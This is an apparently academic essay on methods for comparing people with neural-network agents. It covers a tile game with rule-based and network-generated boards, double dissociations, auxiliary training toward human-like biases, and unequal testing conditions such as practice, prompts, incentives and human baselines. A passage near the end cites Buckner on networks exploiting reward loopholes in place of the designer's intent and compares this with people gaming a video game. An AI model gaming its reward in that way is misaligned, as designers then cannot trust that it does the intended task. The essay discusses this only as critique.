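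Standardised gaps are especially misleading when comparing people with agents, because separate training runs of the same network tend to play almost identically, so their standard deviation is small. For the copy rule, the t-values that Kumar and colleagues published imply that structured and control boards differed by about 1.4 standard deviations for people and 25 for the agent, but the agent's difference in wrong tiles was not necessarily larger.

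Unequal difficulty could also explain why people and agents find different sets easier. If agents are better at the game overall, and extra skill improves scores more on control boards, agents might do best on those boards while people do best on structured ones. But agents would then lead on both sets, as in the first row of the table of crossovers. It is harder for unequal difficulty to explain why people lead on one set and agents on the other, because more skill should help on both. Low reliability can shrink a lead towards zero but can reverse it only by chance.

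Chapman and Chapman (1973) recommended matching tests on reliability and difficulty, using healthy people alone as the standard. This advice is hard to apply to the tile game, because if researchers chose control boards that people found as easy as the structured ones, they would remove the difference they want to study. They need a standard of difficulty that favours neither people nor agents.

Researchers can at least check whether an artefact would explain the result. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* compares true-score variance, the part of the variance in scores not due to random error, for two test conditions in a study of patients with schizophrenia. This variance was 2.74 in the condition with the apparent deficit and 15.76 in the comparison condition. The artefact should have produced the larger deficit in the comparison condition,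 so it was unlikely to explain the result. In the tile game, researchers could estimate reliability by correlating people's averages on 12 boards with their averages on the other 12.

### Could one ability explain a double dissociation?

In a double dissociation, for example, one patient can read but not recognise faces, and another can recognise faces but not read. Neuropsychologists use this pattern as evidence that the two tasks depend on different mental processes, but Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can also produce it. They returned to the debate in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

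In *Beyond Existence*, published in the same journal issue, Kadlec and van Rooij worked out which assumptions the inference requires. In a single-process explanation of the tile game, one underlying quantity, p, determines both the score on structured boards, g₁(p), and the score on control boards, g₂(p), where higher scores are better. If both scores rise with p, whoever leads on one set of boards must also lead on the other, so a change of leader rules out the explanation.

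But one score might rise with p while the other falls. For example, p could be how strongly a player expects boards to follow a certain rule. A strong expectation helps on boards that follow the rule and misleads the player on boards that don't. People and agents could then differ only in p, and the group that scores higher would still change from one kind of board to the other.

To exclude this explanation as well, researchers need a reversed association, in which one comparison changes both scores in the same direction and another changes them in opposite directions. The 2020 results show one. People beat the first agent on both sets of boards but beat the convolutional agent only on the structured ones. No single quantity can explain all three players' scores if each score always rises or always falls as that quantity increases. Two quantities could, such as how strongly a player expects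 red tiles to cluster and how strongly it expects a rule.

This reasoning assumes that the same functions g₁ and g₂ apply to people and networks, which may not be true. Even if the assumption holds, Kadlec and van Rooij show that the two quantities need not be independent. In their counterexample, a score equals p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = −p₁². The score rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, so a reversed association can occur even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

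### Is it the rule that makes the difference?

People might do better on structured boards because of features that accompany the rule, such as long straight lines or closed shapes, rather than the rule itself. Average scores can't rule this out, but people's choices on the few half-finished boards from 2023 are evidence against it. On the copy and symmetry boards, many people chose tiles that the rule required to be red because of tiles elsewhere on the board. A preference for lines or for nearby red tiles would not easily explain those choices.

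The premise about agents is too broad, because all four designs did better on structured boards for some rules. It can hold only for particular combinations of agent and rule. Even an agent that did worse on structured boards might have used part of the rule, with the benefit outweighed by some other way in which those boards were harder.

### Control boards made by a neural network

The main rival explanation is that the two sets of boards differ in more than the rule. A neural network generated the control boards, and it best reproduced the patterns that were easiest for it to learn. The agents are also neural networks, so the same patterns may be easy for them to learn. Kumar and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the control boards reflect the generating network's priors.

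In the same study, the researchers trained an agent only on boards drawn from people's expectations. Unlike people, it still did significantly better on the network-made control boards. They conclude that the agent had learned a different representation from the one people use. But we would also expect this result if the rival explanation were true, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

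Other results count against the strongest version of the objection, that network-made boards are always easier for networks. If that were true, the agents would have done better on the controls for every rule, but for some rules they did not. The convolutional agents also had built-in information about which tiles were neighbours, which the generating network lacked, so their biases differed. However, the generating network may have distorted some rules more than others, which could explain the exceptions.

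Some control boards fitted the 2020 grammar by chance, although they came from the same network as the other controls. People did significantly better on these boards than on the other controls, but agents did not. This suggests that the rule helped people and not agents, though the set of boards was small.

Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't explain why people do better on structured boards, and people and agents would still have different biases. But the agents' results would then show that agents gain more from network-made patterns than from the rule, not that they fail to use the rule at all.

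### Controls that would test the objection

Researchers could generate control boards without a neural network by using a maximum-entropy model. They would choose which statistics to match, and the model would be the most random distribution of boards with those averages. For a board x with statistics f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, its probability is

p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z,

where the researchers adjust the weights λ until the averages match, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

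If the only statistics are colour balance and the pair statistic, the probability that a hidden tile is red, given all the others, is

p(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ₁ − 2λ₂(r − b))),

where r and b are the numbers of red and blue neighbours. With λ₁ = −0.5 and λ₂ = 0.5, a tile with four blue neighbours is red 0.7% of the time, a tile with two of each 27% of the time, and a tile with four red neighbours 95% of the time. Researchers could make boards by filling in one tile at a time, as before, but with this formula in place of the network. They should also check the spread of each statistic, since a mixture of nearly blue and nearly red boards can have the right averages.

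If agents still did better on maximum-entropy boards than on structured ones, while people did worse, the network origin of the earlier control boards could not explain the difference. If the agents lost their advantage, that objection would become more plausible. But they might also lose it because maximum-entropy boards are as random as the matched statistics allow, which may make them harder for every player to predict.

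An ideal player's score would help to separate these possibilities. Let W(s) be the lowest average number of wrong tiles that any player could still uncover from position s. It is zero once the game has ended. Before that,

W(s) = minₐ [P(a is wrong | s) × (1 + W(s, a wrong)) + P(a is red | s) × W(s, a red)].

The minimum is over all covered tiles a, and the probabilities come from the boards that are still possible. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. Each tile is covered, red or wrong, so a 4 × 4 grid has at most 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) positions, and a computer can check them all. A 7 × 7 grid has up to 3⁴⁹ positions (about 2 × 10²³), so researchers would usually need an approximation.

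Suppose the ideal player averages 1 wrong tile on structured boards and 4 on controls, while an agent averages 4 and 5. The agent uncovers fewer wrong tiles on the structured boards, but its average there is 3 above the ideal player's, compared with only 1 above on the controls. It therefore uses the available information much better on the control boards than on the structured ones.

Kumar and colleagues report neither test in their three tile-game studies. The 4 × 4 version would be a practical place to start because researchers could calculate the maximum-entropy probabilities and the ideal scores exactly.

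### From different biases to different mechanisms

If all the premises hold, people and agents have different inductive biases for these boards. People generalise in a way that fits the rule, and agents generalise in a way that fits the shared statistics at least as well. This doesn't show how either of them generalises.

Two players can have the same bias and make the same clicks but use different mechanisms. On rectangle boards, one player might reason about where the corners must be, while another might keep a list of every possible rectangle and cross off those that the uncovered tiles rule out. If both then chose the same tiles, their scores would be the same on any set of boards. People's advantage could likewise come from explicit rules, from memories of many shapes, or from the way their vision groups tiles.

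*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts were known, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal its modules. To identify the mechanism in the tile game, researchers would have to interfere with it directly, for example by having people remember a string of digits while they play, or by disabling parts of a trained network and recording which choices change.

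## Training an agent toward human biases and measuring the change

Researchers can also change how they train an agent, then check whether its scores on structured and control boards move towards the human pattern. Every version of the agent plays the same two sets of boards, so a control set that suits neural networks helps them all. A difference between versions is therefore easier to interpret than a difference between agents and people.

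In this invented example, an agent receives one of two kinds of extra training, and we track the change in its performance gap, which is the control score minus the structured score. Lower scores are better, so a positive gap means the agent does better in the structured condition than in the control condition, as humans do.

| | Structured | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
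| After general training | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| After training on human descriptions | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

General training, such as more practice, improves both scores by 0.4 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Training on human descriptions improves the structured score by 0.6 but worsens the control score by 0.2. A researcher who tested only structured boards would see improvement from both methods and might conclude that both had made the agent more human-like.

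The agent's drop in performance on the control boards is especially informative because general training should not make it worse at either set of boards. General training could still change the size of the gap if one set left more room for improvement.

### Predicting a representation of the board

Kumar and colleagues (2022) used the agent that had trained on the elicited 4 × 4 boards but still did better on the controls as their baseline. They then trained new agents on the same boards to both choose tiles and predict a representation of the complete board, most of which was still covered.

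The representation is a list of numbers, and the agent learns by reducing a combined loss:

L = L_PPO + c × L_task.

L_PPO is the usual loss for the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation. L_task is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and c sets how much this error counts. The researchers set c to about 0.49 after a search. Two extra layers make the prediction from the output of the part of the network that processes the board. Reducing the prediction error therefore changes weights that the agent also uses to choose tiles, although it never receives a description while playing.

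The researchers compared five kinds of representation:

- **Human descriptions:** People described 500 boards in enough detail for someone else to redraw them, with 9 to 12 descriptions per board. A language model converted each description into 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.
- **Template descriptions:** A computer listed the row and column of every red tile, in varying order. The same language model converted these lists into numbers.
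- **Programs without a library:** A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw each board with a pen, using basic commands such as "move" and "turn left". A small neural network guides the search, and its internal activity served as the representation.
- **Programs with a library:** DreamCoder could also save pieces of code that it used repeatedly and treat them as new commands. One of these drew a U shape.
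- **The raw board:** The agent predicted the colours of the 16 tiles directly.

The team trained each kind of agent 15 times and tested it on elicited and control boards that it had not seen in training.

| What the agent predicted | Boards on which it did better | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Control | < 0.0001 |
| Raw board | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Template descriptions | Control | 0.0016 |
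| Programs without a library | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with a library | Elicited | < 0.0001 |
| Human descriptions | Elicited | < 0.0001 |

The agent trained with human descriptions scored best of any agent on the elicited boards. It beat the baseline there (p < 0.0001) but did worse than the baseline on the controls (p = 0.021). Kumar and colleagues report the same pattern for programs with a library.

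### What the raw board and the templates rule out

Extra prediction tasks can help an agent even if they have nothing to do with people. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they help most when the target matters for the main task but is not visible, because the agent must infer what is hidden. The covered tiles meet both conditions. The raw-board agent did much better than the baseline on the elicited boards (p < 0.001), so beating the baseline does not by itself show that human descriptions are special.

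The other four representations all derive from the raw board, so it contains all their information. But it represents the tiles as 16 separate colours, without grouping them into lines or shapes. The agent that predicted the raw board had no significant advantage on the elicited boards, so complete information about the board was not enough to produce the human gap.

The templates test whether language itself produces the effect. For a U made of seven red tiles, a person might write "a U shape in the top left corner", while the template would list seven pairs of coordinates. Both are English text and pass through the same language model. The template agent still did better on the controls, so putting the information into words was not enough to give it human biases either.

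As another check, reported in an appendix, Kumar and colleagues trained an ordinary network to guess hidden tiles on the elicited boards, then trained agents to predict its internal activity. These agents improved on both sets of boards, without the selective change that DreamCoder's library produced.

The researchers tuned the baseline's training settings separately, so differences in settings might explain part of the change from the baseline on either set of boards, including the loss on the controls. For example, the baseline learned from batches of 16 examples and the other agents from batches of 256, and the baseline used a different activation function. The agents with a prediction task shared one group of settings, so comparisons between them avoid this problem.

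The raw-board agent also lacked the baseline's significant advantage on the controls, so some of the change in the gap may come from the prediction task itself or from the new settings. Comparing the agents trained with human descriptions to those trained with template descriptions gives better evidence for the effect of human concepts, because they trained under the same settings and their gaps have opposite signs.

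### Does abstraction explain the change?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the human-like gap to abstraction, the use of general concepts that shorten a description. On average, human descriptions were shorter than template descriptions, and DreamCoder's programs were shorter with a library than without one. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had a library. This correlation was not significant without the library, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034).

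A useful description has to reuse the same concepts across boards, so that learning about one U shape helps with another. Description length measures this reuse only indirectly. For example, numbering the boards from 1 to 500 would give each one a very short description, but an agent would learn nothing about shapes from predicting those numbers.

The comparisons also changed more than the level of abstraction. The language model learned from ordinary text and may represent lists of coordinates poorly, so the template agent may have had a worse target as well as a less abstract one. Adding a library to DreamCoder also changed its network's training examples, because half of them came from programs that DreamCoder made up with its current commands. The agent without a library also scored somewhat better on the elicited boards. A p-value of 0.11 for one agent and a much smaller one for another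 do not establish that their gaps differ, which would require comparing the gaps directly.

Templates that name lines, corners and U shapes could help separate the effect of abstraction from that of human wording. Kumar and colleagues think such templates could work as well as human descriptions if someone chose the right concepts. *LILO* (2023) offers some indirect support from a system that writes programs. Template descriptions that closely matched the target programs generally worked at least as well as human ones, which varied widely. One person described a snowflake drawing only as "boomerang". However, the experiment measured success by the number of tasks solved, so it doesn't show which descriptions would make an agent more human-like.

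### The human gap without the human strategy

An agent can get a positive gap just by doing worse on the controls. If the agent in the first example stayed at −0.2 on structured boards but went from −0.6 to +0.2 on the controls, its gap would be +0.4, the same as after training on human descriptions. So researchers need to report both scores as well as the gap. Even two matching scores would not show whether the agent understood shapes as people do or had learned which fragments were common on the elicited boards.

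Research on language learning also has to check whether training has instilled the intended bias. McCoy and Griffiths meta-trained a network to favour simple formal languages, then tested for this bias by removing one building block at a time from the training languages. When they removed recursion, which lets a unit repeat any number of times, the network needed more examples to learn languages that use it, as expected if training had transferred the chosen bias.

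The effects on English were less predictable. McCoy and Griffiths expected that a building block linking separate parts of a string would increase priming, the tendency to expect a sentence similar to a recent one. Networks trained without that block showed about as much priming as the others. The researchers conclude that the method reliably transfers the bias within the family of training tasks, but that its effects outside that family are harder to predict.

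Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose a different explanation for the networks' success. They found that meta-training on one formal language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000 if that language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism, such as a counter. A network can therefore improve on new languages without learning the whole distribution of languages that the researchers intended as its prior.

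In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks on strings of n As followed by n Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, while the Bayesian learner had found the rule for every n. Only about one string in five million in this language has an n above 38, so a test on randomly drawn strings would almost never reveal the difference.

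Well and colleagues also found that longer training on each language made the network worse at predicting unseen strings. They argue that meta-training had given it only favourable starting weights, not a Bayesian prior. Those weights can still be an inductive bias in the broader sense. The longest training string had n = 16, so the network had generalised well beyond its examples, but it had not learned to count as the Bayesian model did.

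A similar test in the tile game would use familiar shapes at sizes or in positions that never occurred in training. An agent that relied on common fragments should then start to choose different tiles from one that had learned the shapes.

### Later ways of giving networks human biases

Researchers can train a network directly on people's responses instead of using descriptions. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, do this in two stages. They first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, using examples that model generated, then train it further on human answers. They also test each stage alone, so readers can see what the human data add.

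In one of their four tasks, people learned the meanings of invented words from 14 examples and then followed new instructions by producing rows of coloured circles. The researchers trained the network on answers from 166 people and tested how well it predicted the answers of 23 others, who had learned a different set of rules. The next table gives the log-likelihood for each version, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the new answers. Values closer to zero are better.

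| Training | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
|---|---|
| Human answers only | −1,653.6 |
| Bayesian model only | −466.4 |
| Bayesian model, then human answers | −343.6 |

People's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. In 24.4% of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, even though some words were instructions for arranging the circles. This mistake made up 10.4% of the network's errors after the first stage and 44.4% after both. Training on the human data therefore strengthened this human bias in the network, but beyond its level in people. After the second stage, the network also made another human error too rarely, which was to keep the circles in the order of the words when the rule reversed them.

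Experiments on vision show why a control for general improvement remains important. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, adjusted a "teacher" model to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They then trained other models to copy the teacher's similarity judgements. As a control, they also trained models to copy an unadjusted teacher. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the majority of people when the pictures came from broadly different categories. Guessing would give 33% agreement.

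| Model | Before training | Unadjusted teacher | Adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of ViT-B's gain came without any human judgements, much as predicting the raw board improved the agent in the tile game. Copying the unadjusted teacher reduced DINOv2's agreement with people, so its whole improvement depended on the human data.

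Training on more human-like experience can also give a model a human bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes models trained on images altered to imitate how human sight develops. The researchers measured shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. It rose from 0.34 to 0.85 with the full programme, to 0.73 when only contrast sensitivity developed over time, and to 0.41 when only sharpness did. Testing the components separately showed that contrast sensitivity was the main influence.

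### When weaker play on controls is worth the cost

Whether a loss on the controls matters depends on what the agent is for. If researchers want a model of people, reproducing people's weaknesses is part of the aim. If they want an agent that plays well, the importance of the loss depends on how often each kind of board occurs.

In the invented example, training on human descriptions improves the structured score by 0.6 and costs 0.2 on the controls. If q is the share of structured boards, the agent's average improves when

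0.6q > 0.2(1 − q),

which means when more than a quarter of the boards are structured. General training sets a higher standard. Compared with that version, the agent trained on descriptions is 0.2 better on structured boards and 0.6 worse on the controls, so it comes out ahead only if structured boards make up more than three-quarters of the total.

Outside the tile game, human biases have sometimes improved performance. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their models on ordinary image classification with only one labelled example per category, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) fitted a model's prior to human judgements, which also raised its average accuracy at learning concepts. Human expectations are likely to suit many of the tasks used to test machines, because people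 designed or labelled those tasks.

The instruction task used by Lake and colleagues had the opposite result. After training on human answers, the network was better at predicting what people would do, but it made far more errors. So the earlier version would be the better choice for carrying out the instructions correctly.

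## Unequal conditions for people and machines

A person and a machine playing the same boards may differ in experience, in what the researchers told them, in what they gain by playing well, and in how they see the board and enter their moves. If a handicap lowers a player's scores equally on structured and control boards, it can change which player scores higher but not which boards that player finds easier. A handicap that lowers scores more on one set of boards can change both.

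### Prior experience

In the 2020 tile experiment, people played 24 boards without practice, whereas each agent had already played a million. But the agents had no experience outside the tile game, while people had spent years looking at lines, letters and shapes.

It is hard to say whether people or machines have had more relevant experience. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of neural networks undercount what people learn from. A network may learn to label pictures from a database of 14 million, but Buckner estimates that a child who seems to learn what a new toy looks like from a single example gets tens of thousands of training examples. People need at least ten to twelve frames per second to see a film as continuous motion, which suggests that vision takes in about that many images per second. At ten per second, ten minutes with the toy provide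 6,000 views, and the brain adds more by replaying memories during sleep. The estimate is rough because successive views of a toy are nearly identical, and Buckner admits that it is difficult to decide which features of human learning should count.

Unequal experience can mislead researchers about what a network can learn. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, returned to a set of 23 visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of pictures. Earlier researchers had found that networks with up to six layers struggled when the rule depended on whether two shapes were the same, and suggested that solving these puzzles probably requires feedback connections like those in the brain.

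Funke and colleagues used a larger network that had no feedback connections and had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles after 28,000 examples, whereas the earlier study had used a million. With only 1,000 examples, it still did worse on the same-or-different puzzles than on the others. The researchers warn against treating this as a difference from people, because a human visual system that started from nothing might also find those puzzles harder. Their network was both larger than the earlier ones and already trained on photographs, so it's unclear which change helped.

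The tile results likewise don't show that people would learn the boards faster than agents if people also started from nothing. Agents lead on many of the control boards, but people might catch up after a million games. People's lead on structured boards is more reliable, because they had no practice and still beat agents that had practised on that kind of board.

Researchers could reduce the imbalance by letting people practise until they stop improving and giving agents broader training before the game. If the crossover remained after both changes, unequal practice would be a poor explanation for it.

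### Instructions and practice

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns "man" and "cabinets" in between. Nesting more clauses inside each other makes sentences harder. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2024 study in which Andrew Lampinen reversed this verdict. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompt to orient them in a similar way. The models then did as well as people or better, and also handled sentences more deeply nested than any people had attempted. The original comparison had therefore partly measured how well each side understood the task.

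The new conditions were closer to equal but still not identical, because a few written examples are not the same as a training session with feedback. There are also no human results for the deepest sentences, so the models' success on them doesn't show that they surpass people.

Giving everyone identical instructions doesn't solve the problem either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models using the same prompt, a passage to complete. This might have put 21 of them at a disadvantage, because they had been trained to answer questions instead of continuing a text. The researchers therefore retested those 21 with a question in the format each was trained on.

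Instructions can also tell a model to act like a person. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of such instructions by comparing three prompts. The first only describes the task. The second asks the model to simulate a participant and includes the instructions that people received. The third adds a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes. If a model makes human-like errors only with the third prompt, it can imitate human forgetting on request but doesn't normally behave that way.

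### Incentives

Researchers test whether an animal recognises itself by marking its body and showing it a mirror. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal that recognises itself may still ignore the mark because it has no wish to remove it. People can also do badly on a test because they have little reason to try.

In the tile game, the agent lost a point for every blue tile during training, whereas people lost only a little time. Some people may have preferred to guess quickly rather than think carefully. This could have lowered their scores relative to the agent's, but it doesn't easily explain why they did better on structured boards, because people played both kinds of board under the same conditions.

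Incentives matter more when the experiment is about motives. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests language models on games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Its human baseline is 50 people who play all 24 tasks with the same interface and payoff rules as the models, but earn an hourly rate. A person can give points away without losing any money, so generosity in the game might disappear if points were worth money. Paying some participants by the hour and others by their points would show how much the payment method affects their play. Models earn nothing under either method, so the researchers also need to give people and models the same stated goal.

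### Input format

People and language models often receive the same task in different forms. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people played a graphical version of a game, while models played a text version with matching instructions. A difference in their choices could come from how they reason or from how they received the information.

Even plain text reaches a language model in a different form than it reaches a person. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that language models read text in tokens, which are characters or groups of characters treated as single units. A common number such as 100 may be one token, but in a sum such as 100,100,100 + 999,999, the token boundaries may not line up with the columns a person would add. Grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve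 a model's arithmetic, so a model that fails with the usual grouping may still be able to add.

No format suits people and models equally well. In the ConceptARC study, models solved far more puzzles as text than as images. Giving images to both would have made the format the same but put the models at a disadvantage. In a study of abstract rules, giving text to both would be fairer only if people could read grids of digits as easily as they see coloured shapes.

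Researchers can vary the format to see whether the conclusion changes. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) does this in a study of how formal or careful a tweet seems. People had seen two spellings of a tweet side by side, so the researchers showed models the tweets both in pairs and one at a time. They also asked models for a number from 0 to 100 in place of the slider that people had used.

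### The demands of the answer format

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) includes a grammar test showing that direct questions can hide what a model knows. Hu and Frank examined whether such extra demands affect weaker models more, as they do young children. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

One of the researchers' questions is about a chair and a coat that cost $13 together. The chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, though many people first think of $3. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while in the easier version the researchers checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the intuitive one. They also compared these two versions for number patterns. For word prediction and grammar judgements, they compared the model's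 answers to explicit questions with the probabilities it gave to words or sentences.

The gap between the two versions was generally larger for smaller models. This relationship was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for questions like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, and it showed its abilities earlier when the answer format was less demanding. *Auxiliary task demands* used only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably made explicit questions harder for them.

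The answer format can also hide what people know. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied distorted speech that a speech-recognition program recognises but people reportedly hear as noise. In earlier research, nobody could write down what the clips said. Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with easier tasks, each with 100 people. Listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums played in distorted speech. People and the program had more in common than the transcription test suggested.

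Some sensitive measures have no human equivalent. When Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical, the models did poorly. Other researchers put the same material into pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities that models gave them. The models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of sentence, and did worse only on a construction that people also find very hard. Dentella's team objected that such probabilities can't be read from a person, and that people judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it with another.

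*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) replies that the probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to grammar, and that they predict human judgements well. This is a good defence of using the measure to test models. But to compare people's scores with models' scores, researchers need a task that both can do, such as choosing the better of two sentences.

Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is separate from the ability being tested. Language models did as well as people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool.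 People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. Researchers can test the counting explanation by measuring counting separately, or by giving models a program that counts for them.

### Who chose the test items

In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that people can still recognise. They cropped or blurred each picture in small steps until more than half of their participants failed to name the object. The recognition gap is the drop in the recognition rate at the last step. It averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on features that the models did not use.

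But human responses had determined where the cropping stopped. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network in place of the participants, stopping when the network's probability for the correct answer fell below one half. On these crops, the network's gap was 0.99.

| Who or what selected the crops | Whose gap | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Machines | 0.14 |
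| A network | The same network | 0.99 |

This method guarantees some gap for whichever observer is used to select the crops, because the search stops where that observer starts to fail. It doesn't guarantee the size of the gap, and the network's gap of 0.99 shows that it can also depend on very small details. Funke and colleagues conclude that recognition drops suddenly for both people and the network, but at different crops. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the human one is a difference in the share of people who recognise each crop, while the network's is a difference in the probabilities it assigns.

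The 4 × 4 tile study has a similar imbalance, because people's choices produced the structured boards and a neural network produced the controls. The results for cropped pictures show how much such an imbalance can matter, and why researchers should repeat the selection with a machine making the choices instead of people.

### Which people, and how many attempts

A human score depends on who took the test and what counted as success. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 people on all 800 public tasks in the original ARC. Each person normally received five random tasks, with three attempts at each, and learned after every attempt whether the answer was correct. The table shows the average percentage of people who solved each task.

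| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Two | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Three | 76.2 | 64.2 |

Allowing three attempts instead of one adds about 16 percentage points on both sets. An earlier estimate of 83.8% came from only 40 of the training tasks.

Some people also left early, including 242 of the 946 who worked on the evaluation tasks. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the missing results could change the average.

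Participants came from an online marketplace and earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus for solving a randomly selected task and describing the solution adequately. LeGris and colleagues caution that different pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people might have changed the average. They did not vary these conditions, so the study measures the effect of extra attempts but not of pay or recruitment.

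For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person found the solution. This is a much higher standard than the average person's score, because ten or more people usually tried each task. If each person independently has a 35% chance of solving a task, all ten will fail about 1.3% of the time. GPT-6.2's score of 98.5% on the original ARC is far above the average person's but about level with the group's combined result, although the two results may be based on different tasks.

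To compare a model with the group, researchers should also credit it with solving a task if any of ten separate runs succeeds. They should also count the attempts the model makes before it submits an answer. One of the 2024 systems in the H-ARC comparison generated about 8,000 candidate programs before choosing which answers to submit, so its "two attempts" were very different from a person's.

### Guidance on human baselines

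Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, make five recommendations for tests of human-likeness:

1. Compare models with the answers of actual people, using a large enough sample.
2. Compare the full range of answers across a population, not only the majority's choice.
3. Record how certain each person is, and allow answers between yes and no.
4. Base the tasks on a theory of the ability, including its parts and the behaviour each should produce.
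5. Use richer tasks that resemble situations people meet in life.

To support their recommendations, researchers gave 117 people questions from nine existing benchmarks, which cover subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On questions about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would therefore disagree with people more often than not. Some of the disagreement may come from the change of format, because the participants answered with sliders, while the original benchmarks ask for a choice.

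The second and third recommendations keep researchers from assuming that a model which matches a group's percentages also behaves like a person in that group. Suppose half of a group is sure that a dress in a photograph is blue and the other half is sure it is white. A model that answers "blue" on a random half of its runs matches the group's percentages, but it behaves like none of the group's members, who would each give the same answer every time. Researchers therefore need repeated answers from individuals as well as totals for the group.

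*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires a report to state at least how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also explain how the researchers motivated the participants. If people lack enough time, resources or motivation, their scores will be too low, and a model will seem more capable by comparison.

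*STREAM (ChemBio)* aims to measure fairly what people can achieve, so it makes sense to recruit experts and encourage them to do their best. A study of human-likeness may instead need people's ordinary behaviour, including their hesitations and mistakes. The choice of participants should therefore depend on the research question. *AwarenessBench* (2026) makes this choice clear by testing 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers as separate groups, and by listing which aids they could use.

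### Standards that people fail

Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with a human standard that exaggerates how well people perform, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The same bias has affected research on animals. Some experiments tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind plexiglass with a stranger, and researchers then attributed the difference in results to species.

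Neural networks are often criticised for exploiting loopholes in a reward instead of doing what the designer wanted. Buckner replies that people do the same. In the video game *Fallout 4*, players spent hours building and dismantling thousands of statues because each one earned a few points. Networks are also criticised for being unable to explain their decisions. But in experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for another, and most people justified a choice they had never made.

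Critics also point out that networks give confident labels to pictures that look meaningless to people. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list, while people could say that a picture showed nothing. When Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gave people a list of labels too, the people could often guess which label the network had chosen.

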